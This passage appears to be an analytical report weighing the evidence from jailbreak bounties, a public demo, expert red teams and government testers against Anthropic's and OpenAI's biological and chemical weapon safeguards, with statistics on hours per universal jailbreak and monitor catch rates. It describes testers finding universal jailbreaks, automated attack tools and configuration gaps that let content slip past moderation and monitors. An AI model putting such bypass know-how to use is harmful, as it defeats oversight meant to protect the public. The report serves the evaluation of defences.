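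Sharma and colleagues also try to estimate uplift from this result. They treat a weapon project as a chain of steps and give the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each one, as the best participant's record suggests. If every step requires a detailed answer, the chance of completing ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They call the model illustrative, and it depends heavily on the steps being independent and on the attacker having no other way past a blocked step. Someone who can retry or look up the missing step elsewhere has a much better chance than 0.6%.

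The main limitation is that the bounty tested the prototype that refused about 44% of Claude's traffic. It is good evidence that a safeguard can resist skilled attackers for a long time if its developer accepts such a high refusal rate.

### The February 2025 demo

Anthropic's next contest was open to the public and ran from February 3 to February 10, 2025. Participants had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level, despite safeguards that refused far less than those in the previous contest. An automatic grader checked whether each answer was detailed enough to pass, and participants could see the result. Anthropic offered no prize at first, but on February 5 it added $10,000 for the first person to clear all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do it with a universal jailbreak.

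No one cleared every level in the first five days, but four participants (one a team of two) did so on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one used a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline because the participant had to supply part of the last answer and rework the strategy for some other questions. The other two answered all eight questions with strategies that did not qualify as universal. Anthropic paid prizes to all four, totaling $55,000.

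Anthropic counts 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours. The 339 includes only people who passed the first level. If the hours also exclude people who tried and failed to pass it, the total effort was larger.

The grader made some mistakes, but they probably had little effect. It declined to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of submissions for the fourth question. Anthropic found that a corrected rerun would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. Most participants who had this problem submitted again, and Anthropic regraded the submissions of the two who had stopped one level short.

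### Hours per jailbreak

The hours allow a rough calculation of how rare universal jailbreaks are. Suppose they turn up at a constant rate of λ per hour of attack. The chance of finding none in *T* hours is then

P(none) = e^(−λ*T*)

This probability falls to 5% when λ is about 3/*T*. A contest with no success in *T* hours therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, any rate above three per *T* hours. For 3,000 hours, that limit is one per 1,000 hours. When a contest produces successes, the same assumption also gives a lower limit.

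| Outcome counted | Successes | Hours | Rates that fit the result (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bounty, all ten questions | 0 | 3,000 | One per 1,000 hours, or rarer |
| Same, with the mean estimate of hours | 0 | 4,720 | One per 1,600 hours, or rarer |
| Demo, universal jailbreak | 1 | 3,700 | One per 660 to one per 146,000 hours |
| Demo, all eight questions by any strategy | 4 | 3,700 | One per 360 to one per 3,400 hours |

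The range for the demo's single universal jailbreak is so wide that it's nearly useless for planning. If 100 people each spent ten hours a week attacking the safeguards, they would find a universal jailbreak every five days at one end of the range and every three years at the other. A developer could accept the slower rate, but the faster one would keep its engineers constantly busy with repairs.

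One contest ended with a universal jailbreak and the other did not, but both results are consistent with the same rate, such as one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours. The results therefore don't show that the demo's safeguards were weaker than the prototype that blocked 44% of traffic.

Even these ranges are too narrow, because hours of attack are not equal trials. An expert's hour is a harder test than a beginner's. Many people also try the same well-known tricks first, so the hundredth failure with one of them adds almost no information. And people learn as they go, so one person's fortieth hour is very different from another person's first.

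All four successes in the demo came in the last two days of the week, which is evidence against a constant success rate. If effort was spread evenly over the week and successes were equally likely at any moment, the chance of this would be (2/7)⁴, or about 1 in 150. The prize explains some of the clustering, since it was only introduced on the third day, but the chance is still only about 1 in 40 when counting from that day. More likely, success required accumulated work that nobody had completed by the fifth day.

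### The fifty hours that the winners needed

According to Anthropic's safeguards report, the four successful participants in the same demo each needed at least an estimated 33 hours to get past the guards, and 50 hours on average. These per-participant figures and the figure of one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours can both be correct.

The four people who succeeded took an average of about 50 hours each, or about 200 hours together. The other 335 participants spent about 3,500 hours in total, roughly ten hours each, without finishing. Someone attacking the safeguards therefore cannot expect to finish in 50 hours, since most participants never finished. But most of those who failed stopped long before 33 hours, so their results are weak evidence of what they could have done with more time.

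The share of persistent people who succeed would be the useful number for the threat model, but the published figures give only a lower bound. The 3,500 hours could cover at most 106 people who each spent 33 hours, so among participants who went that far, at least 4 in 110, or about 4%, cleared all the levels. If only a handful of people persisted, the share could be well over half. Anthropic could calculate the share from its logs and publish it without helping an attacker.

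The same point weakens the first bounty's result of zero. Its active participants averaged between 16 and 26 hours each, depending on which estimate of the total is right. The fastest demo winner needed longer than that, and the bounty's prototype blocked far more than the demo did. Some participants surely worked much longer than the average, but a good part of the 3,000 hours probably came from people who stopped too early to have a real chance.

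Anthropic used the 50-hour figure to set rewards for its standing bounty, which opened with Claude Opus 4 and pays $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. It notes that the top reward comes to $520 an hour if a skilled person needs about 50 hours. That figure applies only to someone who knows they will succeed. At the demo's overall rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, the expected pay is about $7 an hour. Counting all four people who cleared the levels raises it to about $28, which is still low for a specialist. Whether the bounty attracts enough effort depends on how confident good attackers are in their own skill. Anthropic says it will monitor what universal jailbreaks sell for elsewhere and may raise the rewards if the market pays more.

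### Was the demo easier or harder than real use?

Anthropic argues convincingly that the demo made things easier for attackers, because the grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough. Participants who passed the sixth question needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback to do so, and those who had passed seven questions still needed at least three hours of active work to pass the eighth. A real attacker would have to find out whether an answer was right by acting on it, which is slow and difficult, and a novice might never learn which part was wrong.

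Anthropic also left the safeguards unchanged all week so that people could study one fixed system. In real use, it could investigate accounts that repeatedly trigger the safeguards and retrain the classifiers once it knew of a weakness. At the demo's average of about 80 chats an hour, an attacker working for 50 hours would produce about 4,000 chats, many of them blocked. An account with that record should be easy to notice, although an attacker could spread the work over several accounts.

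In other ways, the demo was an easier test of the safeguards than a real attack would be. It lasted a week, while the attacker in both companies' threat models has weeks or months. Participants moved on as soon as they reached the pass mark, so nobody was trying to get the most complete answer possible. Classifier guards were also unfamiliar in early 2025, and Anthropic expects both jailbreaking techniques and its own defenses to improve. If one skilled person publishes a universal jailbreak, everyone else, including novices, can use it with almost no effort until the developer fixes the gap.

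The bigger problem is that the demo tested a different system from the one Anthropic launched. It also concerned chemical weapons rather than biological ones, as did the automated test in which the attack success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic says that the demo's classifiers never went into production, and that the production classifiers are smaller and have a lower target for false alarms. It accepts that the launched system may therefore be less robust than the demo results suggest.

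Before the demo, according to Anthropic, universal jailbreaks for AI models were widely available and easy for almost anyone to use. In the demo, a few skilled people out of several hundred succeeded, and each needed about a working week and help from a grader. This change seems too large for the differences between the demo and real use to cancel out, though the specific number of hours probably doesn't carry over to real use.

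### Bounties on the guards that launched

Shortly before launching Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) opened an invite-only bounty on an updated version of the safeguards it had built to meet the ASL-3 standard. Participants, including people from the first bounty, attacked the safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and could earn up to $25,000 for each verified universal jailbreak on CBRN topics. The program ended on May 18, four days before the launch, when Anthropic moved the participants to a new bounty on Opus 4.

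This contest tested a system much closer to the product than the demo was, but the results published at the time are vague. Anthropic's safeguards report says that the bounty and other red-teaming had found several methods of extracting relevant information, usually but not always in degraded form, and that Anthropic had effective remedies for them. It doesn't say how many of the methods were universal or how many hours participants spent.

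Cunningham and colleagues published better figures in January 2026 in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which compares four generations of safeguards. The oldest protected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, like the demo's system, used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. This setup matches the May bounty, so the figures probably come at least partly from it, although the paper does not name the campaign. The second system has a single "exchange" classifier that reads each answer together with its prompt. The third uses a small classifier to pick out suspicious exchanges for a larger one to check, and the fourth uses a linear probe for that first step.

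Each contest had eight questions on CBRN weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Model guarded | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks answering all eight questions | Relative computing cost | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
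| Last generation | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | None at full detail | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| With linear probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | None | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The top row is probably the best published evidence about guards like those Anthropic launched in May 2025. Four attacks got answers to every question, and by their finders' own reports they took 27 hours on average, compared with 50 in the demo, which makes the later guards look weaker. Total effort suggests they were stronger. If these participants sent queries at the pace of the demo or of the 2026 contest (roughly 80 to 115 an hour), their 695,000 queries took some 6,000 to 8,600 hours. That would be one complete success per 1,500 to 2,150 hours, compared with one per 925 in the demo.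 With four successes in each contest, neither difference means much, but quoting only one could make the later guards look clearly better or clearly worse.

The newest system received about 198,000 queries over an estimated 1,736 hours of attack. One attack, which took 30 hours of work, counted as a high-risk vulnerability, and none answered all eight questions even at half detail. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as the strongest robustness of the four systems, but an improvement is hard to establish from a single vulnerability. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, and one or none would occur by chance about 12% of the time. Pooling the three newer systems gives stronger evidence of improvement, with 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the oldest system's rate.

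Participants had better tools and stronger incentives in the last two contests, so weaker attacks are unlikely to explain the improvement. Anthropic gave them sample questions with the grading rubrics, raised the top reward to $35,000, paid extra for answers with at least 75% of the detail an unguarded model would give, and shifted reward money from narrow attacks to universal ones. It also replaced four of the eight questions, so the comparison with earlier systems is less exact.

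The paper also notes that 30 hours is the longest minimum discovery time among the four systems. This is weak evidence, because the quickest of 13 finds will usually be quicker than a single find even if both systems are equally hard to break. The researchers acknowledge that such measures depend strongly on how much red-teaming each system received, and they rely mainly on the rate per query. The absence of a universal jailbreak is also limited evidence. By the earlier calculation, finding none in 1,736 hours rules out only rates above one per 580 hours. The first bounty also ruled out some lower rates, but only because it ran longer.

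No participant in the two-stage system's bounty found a jailbreak that drew answers to every question at the level of an unguarded model. According to a footnote in the same paper, however, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty measures what its participants can do within its rules, and the most capable attackers may not enter.

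### The Gray Swan contest on GPT-5

OpenAI has published results from one contest, held on Gray Swan's arena, a platform where people compete to break AI models. Participants tried to get gpt-5-thinking to give answers that scored on ten rubrics about biological weapons. They submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports in 28,367 attempts, which OpenAI gives as an attack success rate of 0.98%.

This rate describes only part of the defense. OpenAI sorted the 277 reports into six jailbreaks and tested its reasoning monitor on ten examples of each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60. OpenAI reviewed the other two and decided that they were not harmful and that the rubrics had wrongly passed them.

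If the 58 examples were independent, a perfect score would imply that the monitor misses at most 5% of such answers. But its results may be similar across ten examples of one jailbreak. If they are always identical, the sample amounts to six trials, and a perfect score is compatible with a miss rate as high as 39%. The true upper limit lies between these two figures.

It also matters whether the participants were trying to get past the monitor. OpenAI says that the monitor *would have* blocked the 58 answers, which suggests that OpenAI ran it on them afterwards. OpenAI adds that people trying to jailbreak the system were blocked about every four messages, but doesn't say whether they saw those blocks as they worked. If they didn't see them, they had no reason to disguise their answers, and the result has the same weakness as any test that replays old attacks against a new safeguard. If they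 did, the result is stronger evidence, and frequent blocks would also give OpenAI many chances to notice an account that needs dozens of answers.

The 0.98% figure is an average over attempts, so it doesn't show whether any attack was universal. Six jailbreaks account for 277 reports, an average of 46 each, and there were only ten rubrics, so one of the six may well have worked on all ten at the model level. OpenAI could have settled this by reporting how many rubrics the best jailbreak satisfied.

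### OpenAI's own biology bounties

OpenAI's bounties explicitly target universal jailbreaks. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), announced the day ChatGPT agent launched, offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the agent to answer all ten biological and chemical safety questions from a clean chat. The first team to get all ten answered using several prompts would receive $10,000, and OpenAI might give smaller awards for partial successes. Testing began on July 29, twelve days after the release, so its results could not have informed the decision to launch.

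OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the prizes and ten questions from July, with testing from September 16, but added a requirement that the winning prompt work "without prompting moderation". An unclaimed prize under the July rules would suggest that nobody got all ten answers with one prompt, whereas under the September rules somebody might have done so and lost the prize for triggering moderation. Excluding such prompts is reasonable if OpenAI expects to ban the account soon afterwards, but the attacker would still have the answers.

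OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the results of either bounty. Participants can't publish them either, because they sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers their prompts, the model's answers, all findings and all communications. Keeping prompts secret is easy to defend, but it is harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing how many people took part, how long they worked and how many of the ten questions the most successful participant got the model to answer. Anthropic has published all three figures for its first bounty. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether a defense withstood thousands of hours of attacks or few people seriously attacked it.

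OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened to applicants in April, cut the challenge to five questions and kept the $25,000 prize. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. The increase could mean that jailbreaks had become harder to find or that too few good attackers were applying, but OpenAI did not explain it in the announcement. The program remains private. OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks and refers researchers interested in biological risks to the invite-only campaigns.

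Human hours may be becoming a less useful measure of attack effort. For GPT-5.6, released in 2026, OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Nobody has published a rate for converting GPU hours into hours of skilled human work. Attackers can automate too, as the experts who broke Anthropic's two-stage system did, and a defense that takes a person 50 hours to break by hand may take much less time with good software.

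## Expert red teams and government testers before launch

Before each launch, the companies also gave specialists early access and asked them to break the safeguards. The specialists included contract biologists, the AI-safety research organization FAR.AI, and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Some had information about the safeguards that an ordinary attacker could not get. The testers found weaknesses in all three systems, but most of the published results are counts reported without the number of attempts.

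The table summarizes the results that OpenAI reported for its two launches.

| Launch | Testers | What they attacked | Time | Findings | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | 16 people with biosafety-related PhDs | Pre-launch product, early safeguards | Not stated | 179 submissions, 16 above the risk threshold | Fixed each one or ruled it allowed |
| Same | FAR.AI | ChatGPT agent | 40 hours over two weeks | Three partial vulnerabilities | Not stated |
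| Same | AISI | o3 with earlier safeguards, then prototypes | Four rounds | Seven universal attacks | Patched all seven, retest to follow |
| GPT-5 | People with or pursuing PhDs | gpt-5-thinking and o3, compared | Not stated | gpt-5-thinking safer in 60% of comparisons | None needed |
| Same | 19 people with biology PhDs | gpt-5-thinking through the API | About 380 hours over ten days | 46 reports, 3 of them actionable | Said its monitor would have blocked the 3 |
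| Same | FAR.AI | The API | 80 hours over one week | Several partial vulnerabilities, one possible complete attack with poor answers | Was fixing some, more work after launch |
| Same | AISI | gpt-5-thinking and prototype safeguards | Not stated | Several jailbreaks of the model, one of which passed every layer | Was still patching that one |

### ChatGPT agent

The 16 biologists belonged to OpenAI's standing network of red-teamers, and all had attacked its earlier reasoning models. They used a version of the product with web browsing and other tools, protected by safety training and early versions of the classifier and monitor. Each chose a rubric that represented part of a weapon project and tried to get the model to supply as many of its listed details as possible.

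OpenAI asked the testers to submit any set of conversations that seemed unsafe when taken together. They made 110 such submissions and flagged another 69 that seemed safe but deserved a second look, including 25 in which the model had been too cautious. Because a submission could combine several conversations, it could reveal harmful information that a tester had collected piece by piece, which a test that grades each answer separately would miss.

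The 16 submissions above OpenAI's threshold are 9% of all 179, or 15% of the 110 if they all came from that group. Neither percentage is an attack success rate, because the testers submitted only what they thought worth reporting. A tester who failed for a week and then succeeded once would add one submission and one success. OpenAI does not report the number of attempts or the hours spent.

OpenAI says that before launch it either fixed each of the 16 through changes to moderation or the product, or decided after manual review that its policy allowed the content. It doesn't say how many fell into each group, which matters because only the fixes closed gaps in the safeguards. Where OpenAI decided the content was allowed, either the rubric overrated the answer's danger or the policy permits something that OpenAI's own rubric rates as dangerous. OpenAI acknowledges that its policy may sometimes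 conflict with expert assessments, since experts don't fully agree about dual-use research.

Each of the three vulnerabilities FAR.AI found got past some of the safeguard layers but not all. FAR.AI warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. But it considered this approach more robust than checking only the final answer, and it found ChatGPT agent more resistant to biology jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way. FAR.AI found no complete jailbreak in 40 hours, which rules out only rates above about one per 13 hours, by the calculation used above for contests. The winners of Anthropic's public demo each needed at least 33 hours, so a team with 40 hours in total could easily have stopped too soon.

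AISI did the deepest testing. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (September 2025), the institute started in May and continued through both launches. It had access to prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse, and the monitor's reasoning about each exchange. OpenAI also turned off account bans, and it turned off individual safeguards when asked to isolate one part of the system. The two teams met about once a week. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again.

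The seven universal attacks came out of this cycle. AISI began with o3, and all seven also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. An attacker may therefore not have to start from scratch when a developer releases a new model with similar safeguards.

Across both launches, AISI filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers, and others led it to change the product or its policy enforcement. One group of faults in the product's configuration let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. The recall figures for OpenAI's classifier and monitor could not have revealed these faults, because they cover only content that reaches the classifier and monitor.

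CAISI also had early access to prototypes and a set of biology queries from OpenAI, but OpenAI published no findings from that work. OpenAI did describe security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT agent. In some circumstances, an attacker could take over the computer systems the agent was using in a session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

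### What "all patched" leaves unmeasured

OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent states that the seven attacks "were all patched" and that OpenAI would share the updated system with AISI for further testing. At launch, the public had only OpenAI's statement that the fixes worked. OpenAI probably did check them, since its September account mentions using a set of AISI's universal jailbreaks to measure and improve the monitor. But that account gives no result, and neither system card contains a figure from a retest.

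Without a retest, readers can infer little from a count of patches about how often an attack would now succeed, because a patch may stop one exact prompt or a whole class of attacks. Testers could write 20 variants of each of the seven attacks and try all 140 on the repaired system. If none worked, the fixes would probably be broad. If 14 worked, the success rate would be 10%, and an attacker would need about ten tries. OpenAI could truthfully say it had patched the original seven in either case.

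The count also does not show how many attacks remain to be found. The number found in each of the four rounds would help, but OpenAI published only the total. A fall from four in the first round to two, one and then none would suggest that universal attacks were becoming rare, while one or two in every round would suggest that AISI stopped because the launch date had arrived.

OpenAI launched GPT-5 three weeks after ChatGPT agent, with the same classifier and monitor. OpenAI reports that AISI found multiple jailbreaks that overcame the model's built-in refusals without making its answers worse. The monitor flagged the resulting content for all but one jailbreak, which got past every layer. OpenAI wrote in the system card, published on launch day, that this one "is being patched". Universal attacks were therefore still possible after the earlier repairs, though GPT-5 was a different model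 and AISI had by then spent two to three months learning how the safeguards worked.

### The biologists' tests of GPT-5

OpenAI ran three campaigns in which biologists tested gpt-5-thinking. In all three, the model could browse the web and run code, and a prototype of the monitoring system was running.

In the first, testers tried to produce harmful conversations and judged whether gpt-5-thinking or o3 behaved more safely. They preferred gpt-5-thinking in 60.0% of comparisons, with a 95% interval from 53.2% to 66.9%. About 200 independent comparisons would give an interval of that width. The advantage is probably real, but the lower end of the interval is close to an even split.

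OpenAI also gives an effect size, Cohen's *h*, of 0.40, which compares the 60% of judgments that favored gpt-5-thinking with the 40% that favored o3. Two equally safe models would split the judgments evenly, and *h* measured against an even split is only 0.20, conventionally a small effect. The comparison also can't show whether either model was safe enough, because one answer will usually seem less dangerous and be favored even when both are dangerous.

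In the second campaign, testers worked with one model at a time and tried to get the most complete answers they could on ten rubrics. OpenAI found the two models' scores relatively similar, with o3 often disclosing slightly more. The fixed tests suggest a larger improvement, with the share of unsafe answers on recorded red-team prompts falling from 17.1% for o3 to 7.9% for gpt-5-thinking. The two measures differ, which may explain part of the gap, but we would also expect a gap if people who can rephrase and persist recover some of the information that the newer model withholds at first.

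In the third campaign, 19 testers looked for jailbreaks in the API and tested how much useful help an attacker could get in a short time. About half had substantial experience attacking OpenAI's models through the API, and OpenAI chose the others for their background in computational biology. The testers shared discoveries in a chat channel and built on each other's work.

OpenAI divides the roughly 380 hours by the 46 reports to get 8.2 hours per report. Most of the reports contained some forbidden content but were of little practical use. Only three contained information that OpenAI considered specific, actionable and useful for weapons development, or one per 127 hours. With so few, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 43 hours to one per 610. These hours can't be compared with the hours per universal jailbreak from the contests, because a report did not have to cover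 a whole domain.

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers across all of the GPT-5 campaigns, which also covered violent attacks and prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that a model reads). In September, OpenAI cited more than 5,000 hours of testing as part of its work on biological safeguards. The system card links only the 380 hours above and FAR.AI's 80 specifically to biology. Unless other campaigns spent thousands of unreported hours on biology, the September description overstates the effort.

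Microsoft's AI Red Team also spent several weeks testing gpt-5-thinking. More than 70 of its own experts took part, and automated tools held almost a million hostile conversations with the model. According to OpenAI's summary, the model was highly resistant to generic jailbreaks sent in a single message, but tailored attacks over several messages occasionally worked. The tests covered 18 kinds of harm, including help with chemical and biological weapons, but the summary doesn't give a separate result for biology.

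FAR.AI had twice as long to test GPT-5 as it had for ChatGPT agent. It found one possible way past the entire monitoring system, but the answers were much worse. Another technique worked generally but got past only some of the layers. FAR.AI thought the monitor and the model's refusals had improved in some respects, but it listed brittle parts of the system. OpenAI said it was working on some of these weaknesses and would strengthen the safeguards after launch. It referred readers to its section on remaining risks for anything it had not addressed, but that section covers broad topics, such as gray areas in the policy, and does not identify any of FAR.AI's findings.

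### "Would have been blocked"

OpenAI says the three actionable API reports "would have been blocked by the generation monitor" (its reasoning monitor). It made the same claim about the jailbreaks from the Gray Swan contest.

However, the testers got the information while a prototype of the monitoring system was running, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. The prototype may have flagged the answers but let them through so that the test could continue. In that case the monitor worked, but the testers may have had no reason to hide anything from it. Or perhaps the prototype missed the answers and a later version catches them, in which case the claim is another report of a patch with no figure from a retest.

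Three cases are also too few to show that the monitor is reliable. On its hard test set, it caught 83.8% of dangerous content. At that rate, it would catch three out of three about 59% of the time, so the result is consistent with its known performance. Even a monitor that misses 63% of such answers would catch all three about 5% of the time.

The claim that a replayed attack "would have been blocked" is also weaker than a claim that a live attack was blocked, because the attacker had no chance to respond to the block.

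OpenAI makes a similar prediction about account bans, because it had turned them off for AISI. It says that building the jailbreak that passed every layer would have set off numerous flags and eventually led to a ban. According to OpenAI, AISI agreed that by the end of the testing, developing such attacks took sophisticated techniques and set off many flags. This is reasonable evidence that a lone attacker would attract attention while developing the attack, but weaker evidence about someone who gets the finished jailbreak from somebody else and skips the failed attempts.

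### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic disclosed much less about outside tests of Claude Opus 4. Its policy requires red-teaming that "demonstrates" that attackers with realistic access and resources are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. As evidence that it met this criterion, Anthropic cited its contests on earlier classifiers, recent tests of release candidates by internal teams and outside partners, and its bounty.

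Anthropic's safeguards report does not name the outside partners who tested the release candidates or state how long they had. It also does not give the number of successful attacks they found, referring only to "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks". Anthropic argues that all of the universal jailbreaks found in intensive testing appeared to weaken the model's answers, but acknowledges in a footnote that it is often unclear whether the loss was large enough to matter. The report does not include scores for those answers, so readers cannot tell how useful they would still have been to an attacker.

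Anthropic says it had "identified effective remediations" for these vulnerabilities. This does not show that it applied them or that they worked. In a separate experiment, Anthropic measured how well retraining stops recorded attacks, but it published no such measurement for the weaknesses its pre-launch testers found.

Anthropic named its government testers in September 2025. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that both bodies tested several versions of the classifiers before deployment, on models that included Claude Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1. They had at least as much access as AISI had at OpenAI. Anthropic gave them versions of the model ranging from unprotected to fully guarded, descriptions of the safeguards' design, a list of known vulnerabilities, and examples of prohibited requests with the criteria for grading them.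 They could also see the classifiers' scores directly, and they were in touch with Anthropic every day during critical phases.

The testers found several universal jailbreaks. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses, but one jailbreak exposed a problem that Anthropic did not think a patch could solve, so it restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. The testers also built software that improves attacks automatically. As of September, they had recently used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic was still using that result to improve its defenses.

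The redesign shows how misleading a count of patches could be. If Anthropic had blocked only that one jailbreak, it could have reported the finding as fixed while related attacks still worked. But Anthropic's account mixes findings from before and after deployment and doesn't date any of them, so readers can't tell which weaknesses remained in the safeguards when Claude Opus 4 went on sale on May 22.

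### Better access, less time

OpenAI argues convincingly that AISI could find failures that malicious users would have much more trouble finding. Testers can have several advantages that an ordinary attacker lacks. A tester who can read the monitor's reasoning learns why an attack failed, and one who can see a classifier's score learns whether a change helped even when the classifier still blocks the answer. Testers with an unguarded model can check whether the answer they extracted is any good. Testers also don't have to replace banned accounts.

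However, most of the testers had little time. The 19 biologists worked an average of 20 hours each, and FAR.AI had 40 hours for one product and 80 for the other. Both companies expect a serious attacker to persist for weeks or months. One person working full-time for two months would put in well over 300 hours, and there may be more than one attacker. Attackers can also keep trying for as long as a model is on sale, whereas a pre-launch test has to end by launch day. AISI had months, but it spent them testing prototypes that kept changing.

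Special access and short testing time affect different results, so their effects don't cancel. A successful attack is less alarming if the testers had special access, since an outsider would probably need longer to find it. Finding no successful attack is less reassuring when the test was short. AISI's complete jailbreak of GPT-5 proves that a gap existed but doesn't show how soon anyone else would have found it. FAR.AI found no complete jailbreak with high-quality answers in 80 hours, which rules out only rates above about one per 27 hours of testing.

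A follow-up test could separate these effects. After AISI found a gap, OpenAI could have given a second team only ordinary accounts, with bans switched on, and recorded how long the team took to find that gap or a similar one. This would have estimated the effort a real attacker would need. Neither company's launch documents estimate this for any of the jailbreaks that government testers found.

OpenAI also supplied some of the biology questions that the government testers, AISI and CAISI, worked on. This limits how many people handle dangerous material and makes results easier to grade, but a successful defense on these questions shows only that the system protects what OpenAI already knew to protect.

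### How long AISI's experts need

UK AISI's own publications measure effort in hours. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on tests of more than 30 AI systems over two years. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested, and it says they reliably extract forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

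That last finding is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's view that jailbreaks usually make the answers worse. The difference may be partly because participants in Anthropic's public demo stopped as soon as an answer passed, while AISI's experts kept working until they had a strong attack. If so, many of the demo's answers were poor because of its rules as well as the safeguards, and a determined attacker could get better ones.

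The best-known figure in AISI's report compares two unnamed systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first and more than 7 hours to break the second. The UK government's announcement of the findings, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations.

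The ratio is correct, but the two systems were not necessarily successive models from the same company. Xander Davies, who works on safeguards at AISI, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) that the institute's times to break the latest models ranged from about half an hour to about five hours, depending on the developer. Models from different companies can therefore differ tenfold at the same moment, and some of the 40-fold improvement may reflect a difference between companies.

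| AISI's comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, both on biology | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from two developers, both on biology | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| One model, other harmful topics against biology | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |

The two times in the first row also measure different kinds of work. The expert used an already public attack on the first system but had to invent a new one for the second. That difference is more informative than the number 40, and it is close to Anthropic's stated goal that universal jailbreaks should no longer be widely available. AISI expects a novice would take far longer than 7 hours to develop such an attack.

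Davies called attack time "a pretty rough metric". It depends on who the expert is, and 7 hours of work by someone who breaks AI systems for a living presumably rests on tools and experience that took much longer to build. UK AISI adds that it measured success by whether the model complied with harmful requests, which doesn't show whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it.

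The third row reflects how narrow the new safeguards are. Davies attributes the gap to deliberate investment in protecting a small set of topics. Even within a protected topic, AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. The number of hours needed to find a universal jailbreak would not reveal these failures, because an expert trying to bypass the safeguards across a whole domain has no reason to report how easy the easiest question was.

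AISI found no strong evidence that greater capability alone makes models more resistant to attack. It warns that a more capable system may be easier to attack if its defenses don't improve too.

Attackers have also kept improving. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Later that year, it tested the safeguards on OpenAI's 2026 model GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. The result is weak evidence of how well GPT-5.5's biological safeguards would have held, because those queries were about hacking, and a model that takes 5 hours to break on biology may take 10 minutes on another subject.

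## Trials of how much a guarded model helps novices

A novice who gets a model to comply must still spot mistakes in its answers, combine the answers and fill the gaps from other sources. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran a trial in which people with no training in biology tried to do this, and compared their scores with those of people who had only the internet. Anthropic's reasons for such trials are that a model's quiz score doesn't show whether its knowledge is useful in practice, and that the fair comparison for a model is the most easily accessible alternative, the internet.

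These trials measure what a person achieves when the safeguards are on or partly bypassed, which is closer to the harm than what the other published figures measure. Judging the safeguards requires three average scores: *C* for people with only the internet, *H* for people with the internet and a helpful-only model, and *G* for people with the internet and the guarded model.

share of the model's help that survives = (*G* − *C*) / (*H* − *C*)

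The share ranges from 0, when the safeguards remove all of the model's help, to 1, when they remove none. Anthropic's trial had all three groups, but OpenAI's had no helpful-only group, so a small gap between *G* and *C* in OpenAI's trial could mean that the safeguards worked or that the model would have helped little even without them.

### Anthropic's trial with a supplied jailbreak

Anthropic gave 24 people up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. The participants had science or engineering backgrounds but no biology experience. Eight had only internet search tools, eight had a helpful-only model, and eight had a guarded model and a tool that applied an expert red-teamer's jailbreak. Graders with extensive biosecurity experience scored the plans against a rubric prepared in advance.

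The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group, with no statistically significant difference. The helpful-only group did significantly better than both. Anthropic concludes that this jailbreak greatly weakens the model's answers. It calls the results preliminary, shows the group scores only in a chart, and does not name the model.

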